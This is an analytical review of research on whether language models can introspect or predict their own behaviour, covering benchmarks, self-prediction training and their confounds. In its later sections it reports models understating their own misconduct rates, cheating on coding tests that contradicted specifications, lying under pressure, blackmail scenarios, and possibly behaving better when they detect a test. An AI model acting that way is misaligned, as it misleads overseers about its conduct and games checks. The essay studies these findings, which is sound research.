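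In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models on a broader version of this task, predicting whether a particular edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. One such edit renamed the parameters in a piece of code the model had misread. Training improved the models' predictions on new cases, including prompts from a different source, but Karvonen and colleagues don't claim that the models used introspection or privileged access. Users may well want to know what would change a model's answer, but in Binder and colleagues' experiments the advantage of self-prediction was clearest on questions few users need answered, such as what the second character of a reply would be.

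### The rephrasing objection

In online discussions of the study, critics offered a simpler account of the training's effect. A trained model may learn to skip "Suppose you were asked" and read the question as "What is the second letter of the next country after Laos, Peru, Fiji?" It picks Togo and answers "o". On this account, the prediction matches the model's behaviour because the same network answered both questions, and GPT-4o predicts Llama less well because it picks a different country.

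On this account, the test measures whether a model can reason in two steps without writing anything down. Models can also do this with ordinary facts, such as when they name the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton". One critic compared the result to splitting a dataset in half and fitting a linear and a logistic regression to each half. The two linear fits may resemble each other more than they resemble the logistic ones, but nobody would conclude from this that linear regression is introspective.

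Members of the research team replied that untrained models do badly on hypothetical questions, which would be odd if these were only the original questions reworded. They added that a model can't pass by repeating its ordinary answer, because a question about one letter of that answer calls for "o", not "Togo". Neither point is decisive, because the hypothetical wording may confuse untrained models until training teaches them to ignore it, and a model could come up with its ordinary answer and then extract the letter by ordinary reasoning.

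In their better reply, the team accepts most of the critics' description. No fact about geography makes Togo the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji. The question has an answer only because a particular model would give one. An outsider with thousands of examples of that model's choices often can't work out the answer, so a model that answers in line with its own choice gives information about itself that the outsider lacks. That is all the study's definition requires. The team compared this to people learning something about their values by imagining what they would do in a moral dilemma.

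The critics and the team disagree mainly about whether this counts as introspection. A model that reads the question as a rephrasing and a model that simulates its own answer would produce the same results in every experiment described so far. Either process would also limit self-prediction to behaviour the model can work out in a single pass, so a critic suggested long outputs as a better test. Someone who dislikes violent films can predict that they would pan one without composing the review in their head, because they know their own taste in general. The trained models failed at this sort of prediction.

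Later papers on introspection also separate the result from its interpretation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that the study meets the condition of privileged access, but not that it shows introspection in the strong sense, because a model can simulate its answer without representing anything about its own states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* attributes the advantage to a model's access to its learned abstractions, without explicit awareness of how it processes information. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) requires a model to outperform another model that sees the same prompt and output.

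### A test that controls for similarity

Llama and GPT-4o differ in design and training data, so Llama's advantage at predicting itself might show only that GPT-4o is a poor stand-in for it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) addressed this problem in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* by comparing models with nearly identical ones. They tested 21 open models from four families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and did not train them to predict themselves.

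Their first experiment used pairs of sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the desk". For each pair, they measured a model's preference in two ways. The direct preference compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences as text:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

To measure the model's stated preference, they asked it a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and compared the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2". They averaged the results over both orders of the sentences to cancel out any bias toward the first option.

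If a model can consult its own probabilities, its stated preferences should track its direct preferences across many pairs of sentences, and track them better than they track another model's direct preferences. But a model always resembles itself more than any other model, so some advantage would appear even without privileged access. Song and colleagues therefore measured how similar two models were by correlating their direct preferences. They then asked whether a model's stated preferences fit its own direct preferences better than this similarity would predict.

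The first experiment focused on 294 pairs of sentences on which at least some models disagreed, because a pair that every model gets right can't reveal anything specific to one of them. In a second experiment, the models chose between two words to continue a text. The texts were passages from Wikipedia and recent news, nonsense sentences, and random strings of words. Neither word is a correct continuation of nonsense, so two models can't agree merely because both know the right answer.

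The models judged grammar well by both methods, but the two methods often gave different answers. On the 294 pairs, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. Stated preferences tended to fit the direct preferences of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. Once Song and colleagues accounted for similarity, no model's stated preferences fit its own direct preferences better than expected.

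The OLMo 2 models provide the clearest comparison because some of them differ only in the random seed, which changed the order of the training data. On the grammar pairs, the average correlation between one OLMo model's stated preferences and another's direct preferences was 0.145. It was 0.011 lower when both preferences came from the same model. In the word-prediction experiment, the average correlation between different models was between 0.15 and 0.40, depending on the type of text, and using the same model raised it by at most 0.008. None of these differences was statistically significant.

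### What the null result leaves open

The finding weakens the case for privileged access in models without special training, but Binder and colleagues had also found little evidence of it in such models. Before training, only GPT-4o beat the baseline, and only slightly. Song and colleagues trained none of their models to predict themselves, so their results don't rule out that training brings out an ability the models otherwise don't use. They acknowledge that other models or settings might give a positive result.

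The two studies also measured different things. Binder and colleagues asked models about the text they would output in reply to a prompt. Song and colleagues compared models' judgements about sentences with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. Some of their questions were about which sentence the model would be more likely to produce, but others were only about English. A model can answer a grammar question correctly without consulting its own probabilities, so a weak correlation on those questions isn't necessarily a failure of self-knowledge.

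Comparing near-identical models also has a drawback, since it shrinks the advantage that self-knowledge can produce. Suppose two models give the same answer to 95 of 100 prompts. If each predicts the first model's answers by working out its own, the first will be right 100 times and the second 95 times. Perfect self-knowledge would then give an advantage of only five percentage points, which a small or noisy experiment could miss.

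Still, Song and colleagues identified a gap in *Looking Inward*. The paper's definition of introspection requires a comparison with a model that has the same training data, but GPT-4o had only examples of Llama's behaviour, which Binder and colleagues assumed would be roughly equivalent to that data. Comparing two nearly identical OLMo models would come much closer to meeting the definition.

Neither study combined the two methods. A researcher could train one OLMo model to predict itself, train its near-twin to predict it from the same examples, and score both on prompts to which the two models give different answers. If the near-twin did equally well on those prompts, similarity could account for much of Llama's advantage over GPT-4o. If the self-predicting model did better, general similarity would no longer be enough to explain the result. The rephrasing objection would remain, because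 a model that just answered the rephrased question would also do better.

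## Introspect-Bench and the Self-Execution Benchmark

Song and colleagues found no sign of privileged access in models without self-prediction training. Two other studies of such models reached conflicting conclusions. In *Me, Myself, and π*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a test called Introspect-Bench and concluded that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can predict it. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, researchers at Ariel University concluded that even the most capable models struggle to anticipate their own responses.

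### Predicting a decision before reasoning about it

In two Introspect-Bench tasks, a model predicts its own future output. In the k-th word task, described in the first section, it names a particular word of the answer it would give. In the other, it predicts, without writing any reasoning, what it would decide about an ethical dilemma after thinking it through.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 750 dilemmas, one for each combination of a moral conflict (honesty against harm, for example), a relationship, a setting and a complication. Each dilemma offers two actions, A and B. Three language models then acted as judges, and the researchers kept the 196 dilemmas on which the judges disagreed enough. They asked each test model for its probabilities of taking A and B in three ways:

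- Reasoned: the model thinks step by step and then states its probabilities. The average over ten runs is the correct answer.
- Predicted: the prompt announces that the model is about to reason about the dilemma, tells it not to solve it yet, and asks what probabilities it will give afterwards.
- Direct: the model states its probabilities at once, with no mention of a future self.

The reasoned answers come from separate contexts, so the prediction can't change them. But in those answers the model only states how likely it would be to take each action, and never takes one.

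To measure how far apart two pairs of probabilities are, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For reasoned probabilities p and predicted probabilities q, it is

KL(p ‖ q) = p(A) log[p(A)/q(A)] + p(B) log[p(B)/q(B)]

The divergence is zero when the two pairs match and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.8 after reasoning, 0.7 when predicting and 0.5 when answering directly. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.03 for the prediction and 0.19 for the direct answer. The direct answer is a useful baseline because a model that usually keeps its first answer after reasoning could predict itself well just by reporting that answer.

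On average, the predictions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were much closer to its reasoned answers than its direct answers were. The researchers take this to show that models have access to their later decisions before they reason. But they present the comparison for only this model, and describe the results as especially striking in "certain large models".

### Other ways to get closer

More cautious answers could produce the same gain. If the reasoned probability of A is 0.8, a direct answer of 0.99 has a divergence of 0.43, while an answer of 0.9 has a divergence of only 0.04. The measure heavily penalises giving a very low probability to an option that turns out to be fairly likely. A model that becomes less extreme when asked for a forecast would therefore score better even if it could not predict where its reasoning would lead. Moving every direct answer a fixed fraction of the way towards 0.5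 and measuring the divergence again could test this explanation.

The self-prediction prompt may also make the model read the dilemma more carefully. The model would then get closer to the reasoned answer by solving the problem better, not by predicting itself. The researchers guess that the prompt leads to "a more careful and broad analysis" of the dilemma, which fits this explanation at least as well as theirs.

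Better reading can improve unreasoned answers. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), giving models the same prompt twice improved their unreasoned answers in 47 of 70 tests and worsened them in none. A model reads from left to right, so it can interpret the early words in light of the later ones only in the second copy. Extra length doesn't seem to help by itself. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that adding up to 1,000 tokens of counting had practically no effect, while repeating the question modestly helped GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus models. If the self-prediction prompt improves reading, its content must be responsible rather than its length.

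The content of a model's reasoning also affects its moral choices. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that two open models sometimes chose an action they had judged wrong in a separate run. Reasoning about the stakes before choosing moved their choices back towards their own judgement more than a non-moral task of the same length did.

How well careful reading explains the gain depends partly on the wording of the direct prompt. The appendix to *Me, Myself, and π* prints two versions. One just asks for the probabilities, and the other first tells the model to think carefully through the scenario. If the researchers used the second version as the baseline, telling a model to be careful isn't enough to explain the gain.

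A model's forecast might also draw on where reasoning tends to lead AI models in general. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, switched reasoning on and off in five models and found that reasoning changed only 1% to 9% of their verdicts on 100 moral scenarios. On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed without reasoning, the share of model pairs that agreed rose from 54% to 67%. That rise could be due to chance, since it isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests Madur ran. But if reasoning does make models agree more on disputed cases, a model could improve its forecast by predicting what any careful reasoner would conclude. The dilemmas in Introspect-Bench are all disputed, because the researchers kept only those on which the judges disagreed.

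The best argument for real introspective access is that a model's later decision often seems to exist inside it before it starts to reason. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used simple probes to predict five small models' final answers from their internal activity just before they began reasoning. The probes ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case more than 99% of the time on questions about whether a social interaction was acceptable, and 69% to 88% of the time on logic problems. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found similar early signs of whether reasoning models would decide to use a tool.

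Both a prediction and a direct answer could draw on a decision of this kind. The gain in Introspect-Bench has to come from cases where the direct and reasoned answers differ. Reasoning barely changed the models' accuracy on Cox and colleagues' social questions, so those questions are not the relevant cases.

A useful generic-subject control would ask what a capable AI system would conclude about the dilemma after reasoning. Blandfort and Pawar found that, for other kinds of conduct, answers to such a question predicted a model's behaviour as well as the model's answers about itself.

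### The proposed mechanism

The Carnegie Mellon researchers looked for a mechanism in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They studied its attention, which is how a model draws on earlier tokens when it handles a new one. On a sample dilemma, the self-prediction prompt and the direct prompt began to lead to different answers at layer 60, where attention from the last token was spread more widely under the self-prediction prompt. Copying that attention pattern into the direct run produced 23.9% of the shift between the two answers. Attention at this layer was consistently more spread out under the self-prediction prompt across the dilemmas.

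The pattern therefore has some causal effect in the sample case, but about three quarters of the shift must come from something else. Wider attention could also be a sign of careful reading rather than prediction. The self-prediction prompt is longer too, which gives attention more tokens to spread over, so another long prompt might have a similar effect. In Bae's study of paradoxes, circular problems did not spread attention more widely than their closely matched counterparts, which is a reason for caution.

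In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-8B to produce arbitrary words as the first or second word after particular prompts. The model became better at naming those words when asked what its first or second word would be, although it had never trained on such questions. But the researchers allowed it to output only the 50 trained words. The rephrasing objection also applies here, because the model may have just produced the word it had learned to associate with the prompt.

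### A small advantage over other models

Introspect-Bench also compares each model's predictions about itself with other models' predictions about it. It reports that the self-predictions were more accurate (p = 0.021), meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about 2% of the time if models had no real advantage in predicting themselves.

The table below gives the published scores and the mean of the named rows. Two of the tasks in it work backwards from an output to its source. In one, a model picks which of several similar prompts produced a text. In the other, it guesses a secret word from a list of clues.

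| Row | k-th word | Dilemma | Prompt from text | Word from clues | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 57.0% | 58.6% | 60.7% | 91.4% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.4% | 70.3% | 42.2% | 93.9% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 63.0% | 47.1% | 99.2% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 56.4% | 65.1% | 42.4% | 96.5% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 58.6% | 68.0% | 42.2% | 91.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.6% | 64.0% | 46.3% | 97.6% | 62.6% |
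| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.0% | 57.3% | 39.1% | 97.3% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.6% | 62.7% | 36.4% | 96.3% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.8% | 61.4% | 41.5% | 95.3% | 61.5% |
| Hermes 4 405B | 38.2% | 54.1% | 36.3% | 94.5% | 55.8% |
| Mean of the rows above | 52.3% | 62.5% | 43.4% | 95.3% | 63.4% |
| "Self Introspection" | 54.5% | 68.7% | 39.1% | 94.4% | 64.2% |

The researchers discuss the named rows as if they were each model's score at predicting itself, but the arithmetic suggests otherwise. Every named model's score on the clue task corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 490, which is 10 × 49. The "Self Introspection" score corresponds to a whole number out of 539, which is 11 × 49. Eleven models took part, so each named row probably shows how well that model predicted the ten others, and the last row how well all eleven predicted themselves. (The eleventh model,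 GLM-4 32B, has no row of its own.)

If so, models named the right word 54.5% of the time for themselves and 52.3% of the time for others. Most of that score must come from how predictable the words are, because models with no special knowledge of the target do almost as well. The advantage of self-prediction rises to about six points on the dilemmas, but models did slightly worse with their own outputs on both backward tasks. Over all four tasks, the advantage is 0.8 points, and five of the ten named models predicted others better than the average model predicted itself.

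Even a large advantage wouldn't establish privileged access here. Unlike those in Binder and colleagues' study, the outside models hadn't trained on examples of the target's behaviour, so they lacked evidence that an outside observer could have had. The appendix also contains no prompts about a different model. If the outsiders received the same prompts, they were predicting themselves, and the result shows only that a model resembles itself more than it resembles other models. Song and colleagues designed their experiments to rule out this explanation.

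### Associations, difficulty and refusals

The Self-Execution Benchmark tested 15 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the association task, a model lists five words it associates with a target word. In a separate session, it reads candidate words and picks the ones it thinks were on its list. The best model, o4-mini, judged 63% of the candidates correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

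A coin toss is too weak a baseline for this task. Most of the candidates weren't on the models' lists, so always answering "not on my list" would score above 50% and might beat o4-mini. The models instead said too many of the words were on their lists. They may have judged whether each word was related to the target, without accounting for the list having only five words.

In the difficulty task, a model sorts four exam questions from easiest to hardest for itself. The correct order puts questions the model answers correctly ahead of those it gets wrong, and then ranks them by how many tokens it used. The score is the share of the six possible pairs that the model orders correctly. GPT-4.1 scored 73%. Models that reason in writing answered more of the exam questions correctly than comparable models that don't, but were no better at sorting them, averaging 68.3% against 68.7%.

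Some of that success needs no self-knowledge. The questions came from ten subjects, and anyone could guess that abstract algebra takes more tokens than geography. The benchmark doesn't have models predict each other's results, so it can't show how accurate such guesses would be. The answer key is also noisy. The reasoning models answered 88% of the questions correctly, so token counts alone decided most of their pairs, and two similar questions could easily swap order if the model answered them again.

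The refusal task uses about 1,000 requests, some of them harmful. A model predicts whether its response will provide an answer, and then responds to the request in a second session. In a third session, it reads its response and judges whether it provided an answer, and the prediction is scored against that judgment. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions matched its judgments only 32% of the time. Nearly all the models erred mostly by predicting that they wouldn't answer and later judging that they had.

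### When a model writes its own answer key

A score of 32% is too low to be the result of guessing. Some of the misses may be formatting failures, which the researchers counted as errors. If those don't explain the score, the prediction and the verdict must have disagreed systematically, and the test can't show which was wrong. For example, the model might decline to explain how to pick a lock but describe how locks work. Whether that counts as an answer is debatable, and the model could judge it differently in each session.

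Mistakes in the verdicts usually lower the score. If a model predicts its refusals correctly 90% of the time, judges its responses correctly 80% of the time, and makes independent errors in the two, its predictions and verdicts will agree in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases. Shared errors raise the score. A model that wrongly counts every evasive reply as an answer, both when it predicts and when it judges, would be scored as correct on all of those replies.

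Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models a similar question but used an automated classifier to sort the responses. Accuracy ranged from 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B to 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But many of the requests were plainly safe or plainly harmful. On requests where a model's behaviour was less consistent, accuracy was 56% to 79%.

Researchers who use an outside classifier still have to decide what counts as a refusal. Gondil's main analysis included partial refusals, in which a model declines one part of a request and helps with another. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's stayed at about 80%. GPT-5.2 therefore predicted its own refusals better than Llama did under the broader definition, but worse under the narrower one. If a prediction prompt doesn't define refusal, the model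 has to guess which definition the researcher will use.

A model can score well even when the answer key is based on its own verdicts. The best model on the refusal task was again o4-mini, and its average of 73% over the three tasks implies a refusal score of about 89%.

### A question the model would get wrong

The Ariel researchers also asked each model to write a multiple-choice question that it would get wrong, and to supply the correct answer. This is possible because the model writes the question in one run and answers it in another. In the first run, it could multiply two large primes and ask for a digit of each factor, which it would struggle to recover in the second. No model wrote a question like this. Nearly all wrote factual questions that they could answer. For example, a small Llama model asked for the capital of France, said it might choose Berlin, and then answered correctly.

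### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies' scores differ less than their conclusions. Self-predictions in Introspect-Bench averaged 64%, while averages on the Self-Execution Benchmark included 73% for o4-mini and 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared its models with. The Carnegie Mellon researchers compared models with one another, so they counted a small lead as success. The Ariel researchers compared them with a coin toss and with perfect self-prediction, so they considered 73% a poor result.

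Neither study reports a most-common-answer baseline. Zeng and colleagues subtracted baselines of this kind from the scores of 18 models on nine self-prediction tasks. The highest average skill, meaning the score left after subtraction, was 0.147, from DeepSeek-V3.1. This is less weak than it looks, because the baseline limits how high skill can go. With a baseline of 0.7, a perfect predictor would reach only 0.3. The best untrained models do seem to predict their own behaviour better than a constant guess would, although this may come from general knowledge of language models.

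The tasks also differ in how much a model can work out before writing an answer. It can immediately form a view on a dilemma or a harmful request, but it can't count the tokens in an answer it hasn't written. Binder and colleagues' trained models also failed to predict properties of long outputs. The results for o4-mini fit this explanation, since it scored about 89% on refusals, 67% on difficulty and 63% on lists of five associations. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results don't fit, since it scored 71% on difficulty and did worst on refusals. However, its refusal score is also the one that depends most on the model's own verdicts.

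## Strangers to Themselves: predicting one's own conduct

Most of the tests described so far concern a single reply, such as one word of an answer or one refusal. A developer is more likely to want to know how often a model gives in to a user who is wrong, or breaks company policy when a customer insists. In *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models can predict such rates. They used nine evaluations and twelve model configurations: six small and mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

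### Conditions, rates and noise ceilings

In the sycophancy evaluation, a model answers a multiple-choice exam question, and a user then insists that a different option is correct. Each of the 57 exam subjects is a condition, and its rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons. The model predicts this rate in a separate context.

The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. It is 1 if the two rise together along a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Predictions that are too high or too low by the same amount everywhere don't lower the score. Suppose a model gives in on 10%, 20% and 30% of questions in three subjects. Predictions of 40%, 50% and 60% score 1. Predicting 20% for all three is closer to the truth but scores 0, because it doesn't distinguish between the subjects.

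Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject, so its self-report could not be correlated with its behaviour across subjects. Blandfort and Pawar then showed it the exact test questions one at a time, including the user's objection, asked for a prediction on each, and averaged the predictions within each subject. These averages had a correlation of +0.20 with Llama's behaviour. The average measured rate of the other models, which can be calculated without asking Llama anything, had a correlation of +0.37.

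Even a perfect predictor's correlation with the measured rates would be below 1, because those rates contain chance variation. Suppose the true rates average 30%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across subjects, and the researcher measures each from 20 answers. About 71% of the variance in the measured rates then comes from true differences between subjects, and a predictor that knew every true rate would have a correlation of √0.71, or 0.84. Researchers need this limit, called the noise ceiling, to tell whether a low correlation is due to poor prediction or noisy measurement.

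Blandfort and Pawar estimated a ceiling for each combination of model and evaluation by simulating repeated measurements. They excluded combinations in which the behaviour never varied or less than half of the variance was real, leaving 93 of 108. In the simulation, they treated the measured rates as the true rates, which counts some chance variation as real and probably makes the ceilings a little too high.

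### Removing the model from the question

The table shows the average correlation between a model's predicted and actual behaviour for five prediction methods. In the first two columns of numbers, the model predicts its own behaviour, first from a general description of the situation and then from the exact test questions.

| What the evaluation measures | Itself, description | Itself, exact questions | AI agents in general, exact questions | Other models' answers about themselves | Other models' behaviour |
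|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic bias in decisions | −0.11 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.29 | +0.31 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.00 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.28 | +0.46 |
| Exam accuracy | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.62 | +0.83 |
| Giving in to pushback | +0.03 | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Choosing wrong answers that earn more points | +0.02 | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.53 | +0.89 |
| Breaking an airline's booking policy | +0.01 | +0.11 | −0.09 | +0.24 | −0.09 |
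| Handing a customer to a human | +0.08 | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.21 | +0.38 |
| Lying under pressure | +0.08 | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.17 | +0.73 |
| Blackmail, leaks and letting someone die | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| **Average** | **+0.04** | **+0.24** | **+0.28** | **+0.35** | **+0.53** |

Seeing the exact questions clearly helps, but any careful reader could use the information in them. The generic-subject control keeps the questions but asks the model what capable AI agents in general would do. If the model knows its own tendencies, it should predict better when asked about itself. It showed no such advantage, as the self-prediction correlation was 0.03 lower than the generic-subject correlation, with a 95% interval from 0.10 lower to 0.03 higher.

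This control doesn't rule out that a model might work out its own response and report that, whichever subject the question names. In an ablation on the six smaller models, Blandfort and Pawar removed "you" from the description as well as the question, and the two versions still did equally well. But the model had to read the test questions, which may be enough to trigger its usual response.

A better check is whether a model's answers match its own behaviour more closely than other models' behaviour. They should if the model works out its own response, even when the question is about AI in general. The self-predictions fit the answering model's behaviour at +0.27 and other models' behaviour at +0.25, a difference too small to be strong evidence that models do this. The advantage was larger on the data used to develop the methods, at 0.21 for forbidden tools and 0.17 for exam accuracy, but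 on the held-out test data it was −0.11 and +0.03.

The score of +0.35 for other models' answers about themselves overstates how much outsiders know, because averaging many models' answers cancels out some of their individual errors. The +0.25 is the fairer comparison because it is based on one model's answers at a time. Still, a developer can get a better prediction from the average, without asking the model concerned.

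The predictor in the last column uses no self-description, only what the other models did. Its lead shows how much of the variation in behavior between situations is common to many models. A model could know itself well and still predict its own behavior less accurately than this predictor, because the predictor draws on measurements of other models in the same conditions.

Giving a model its own track record didn't reveal an advantage either. Given its measured rates on other conditions as examples, a model scored +0.19 at predicting its remaining rates, while a fixed outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, scored +0.28 from the same record. Because the analyst may simply be better at extrapolating, Blandfort and Pawar also had each of the six smaller models predict from every model's record. These models did about as well with another model's record (+0.25) as with their own (+0.24).

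### How much there was to know

A model can't show self-knowledge on an evaluation where all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of reliable variation that is specific to a model as

model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation between its behaviour and the other models' average behaviour, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.85, the share is about 0.5.

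The share was about 0.04 for exam accuracy and 0.10 for choosing wrong answers that earn more points, so failing to find self-knowledge there is weak evidence that models lack it. It was about 0.76 for demographic bias and 0.97 for breaking airline policy. But in the airline tests the model saw only the start of a long interaction, and it may have predicted poorly because the rest was hard to foresee. Demographic bias is therefore the more informative case. Models differed a lot and saw everything that defined each decision, yet they predicted their own behavior no better than that of AI agents in general.

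These shares are upper limits on what a model could report, since a tendency can be stable without being accessible to the model. They also depend on which other models are in the pool, because adding close relatives of a model would make its behaviour look less distinctive.

All these correlations compare situations for a given model. A self-description that fails to distinguish between situations could still show how one model differs from another. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using 300 questionnaire items about typical chatbot habits, such as refusing too readily. The study compared the models' answers with 151 people's ratings of the models' actual replies. The correlation across models averaged only 0.09.

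The ratings were noisy, but not enough to explain why the models' self-descriptions matched them so poorly. For caution, the most reliably rated trait, perfect self-descriptions could have reached a correlation of about 0.78 with the ratings, but the actual correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while the raters found it slightly more guarded. Self-descriptions matched the ratings better for wordiness, with a correlation of 0.40. That was 71% of the highest correlation possible given the noise, but with 25 models the margin of error included zero.

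### The flattering shift

Naming the model changed the level of the predictions, which correlation ignores. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misconduct, Blandfort and Pawar found that models working from a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general (95% interval 11 to 19). With the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is creditable, their predictions from a description were 7 points higher for themselves, so models don't simply give themselves lower numbers. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

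A model's prediction about itself can be more flattering than its prediction about AI agents in general and also more accurate. When models predicted how often they would choose wrong answers to earn points, their self-reports were on average 2 percentage points too low, while their predictions for AI agents in general were 31 percentage points too high. Across all nine evaluations, asking about AI agents in general removed most of the bias, reducing the average understatement from 19 percentage points to 7. But it didn't make individual predictions more accurate, as the typical error, ignoring its direction, was 27 percentage points for the generic question and 25 for the self-report.

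Part of the shift may occur because models interpret "Would you?" as a question about their policy, and a question about AI agents in general as a request to estimate frequency. In the ablation, changing only the subject of the question reduced the share of answers that were exactly zero from 72% to 49%. Incriminating detail can also lower predictions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average predicted rate of choosing wrong answers for points fell from 75% to zero when the prompt spelled out what the behaviour was.

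Models might have accurate information about their rates but not report it when asked directly. Blandfort and Pawar tried a survey technique that lets people admit to something indirectly. The model gives only the number of behaviours on a list that it would engage in, and the researcher compares the counts for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour. On the six smaller models, the rates estimated this way did not correlate with the models' actual behaviour. A few other methods, such as asking in slang, produced a signal for only one model.

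All twelve entries denied that they would use a forbidden tool. In the test, this was true of three of them, GPT-5.5 with and without reasoning and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning, which never used one. Correlation can't measure the accuracy of their denials, because their behaviour didn't vary. But the models that did use the tool gave the same denial, so it can't be used to tell the two groups apart.

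Two other studies found models claiming better conduct than they showed. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) reports that 24 models rated their own altruism at 77.5% on average and acted altruistically in 65.6% of choices. Calling this a 12-point gap assumes that a questionnaire score and a rate of choices share the same scale. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), models answering as themselves chose a dishonest shortcut in 1 of 700 written dilemmas. In a second experiment, five models worked on coding tasks whose tests contradicted the specifications. Two Claude models never cheated, but the other three cheated in 65% to 86% of attempts. The contrast shows that a model's answer to a hypothetical may reveal little about its work on a real task, but it doesn't measure the error of a particular prediction, because the dilemmas and the coding tasks were different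 situations.

### Frontier models

Blandfort and Pawar did not detect better self-prediction in more capable models, but they did not rule it out. They compared frontier and smaller models on four text evaluations, because some frontier models behaved too uniformly on the others. The correlation for bare self-reports was 0.02 higher in the frontier models, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.17. An increase of 0.17 would be substantial for scores this low. Across the twelve entries, higher exam accuracy was associated with better self-reports (a correlation of +0.48), but a correlation that strong could easily arise by chance in so small a group.

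When shown the exact questions, frontier models scored +0.36 and smaller ones +0.32. Reasoning improved these predictions for two of the three frontier models. It also improved their predictions about AI agents in general, which suggests they were reading the questions better. All the reasoning runs used the low-effort setting, and more reasoning might give a different result.

### The signal that remains

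The study's strongest evidence for some self-knowledge is a partial correlation. Blandfort and Pawar removed the part of a model's behaviour and predictions that the other models' average behaviour could explain, then correlated what was left. The correlation for bare self-reports was +0.04, which could be chance. For predictions from the exact questions it was +0.12, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.20. Most of that correlation came from demographic bias and giving in to pushback.

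Self-knowledge would produce a positive result, but so would interpreting the questions well in a way that adds information missing from the other models' average. A separate check on the smaller models favours the second explanation. If asking about "you" draws on self-knowledge, the difference between a model's answers about itself and about AI in general should correlate with how its behaviour differs from other models'. In four versions of the comparison, the correlation was between −0.03 and +0.05. The intervals extended up to 0.13, so a small effect remains possible.

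A model's answers about itself may also be informative but misleading if taken at face value. In the sycophancy test, some models consistently rated themselves firmest in the subjects where they gave in most. A researcher who learns this from other data can reverse such a model's answers to get a useful prediction.

The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. If that made them behave better, the measured rates don't represent ordinary use, and it could explain some of the zero rates among frontier models. Blandfort and Pawar's controls can't detect whether this happened.

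### One answer or a rate across situations

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the trained models in Binder and colleagues' study had an easier task. The computation that produces a reply may already contain the feature to be predicted, such as the second character, so training only has to teach the model to report it. No single computation of this kind contains the rate at which the model gives in across a hundred algebra questions. The weights determine that rate, but the model would have to answer many questions and count the results to find it. Likewise, a person can work out what they would say next without knowing how often they interrupt people. In Blandfort and Pawar's own training experiment, models learned to predict single answers without getting better at predicting rates.

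They offer this as an interpretation, and it explains some of their results better than others. It fits the failure of bare self-reports, which require the model to give a rate. It doesn't fully explain the weak predictions from exact questions, because there the model considered one question at a time and the researchers did the averaging. The subject of the prediction probably matters too. In the preprint of Binder and colleagues' study, Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when challenged, even though that is also a single response.

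Blandfort and Pawar propose two tests. In the first, a model would see all the questions for a condition together and predict the overall rate. If counting across cases is the obstacle, this should work less well than averaging separate predictions. In the second, the model would write out its answer to each question before predicting. An improvement would suggest that models can simulate themselves but don't do so unprompted.

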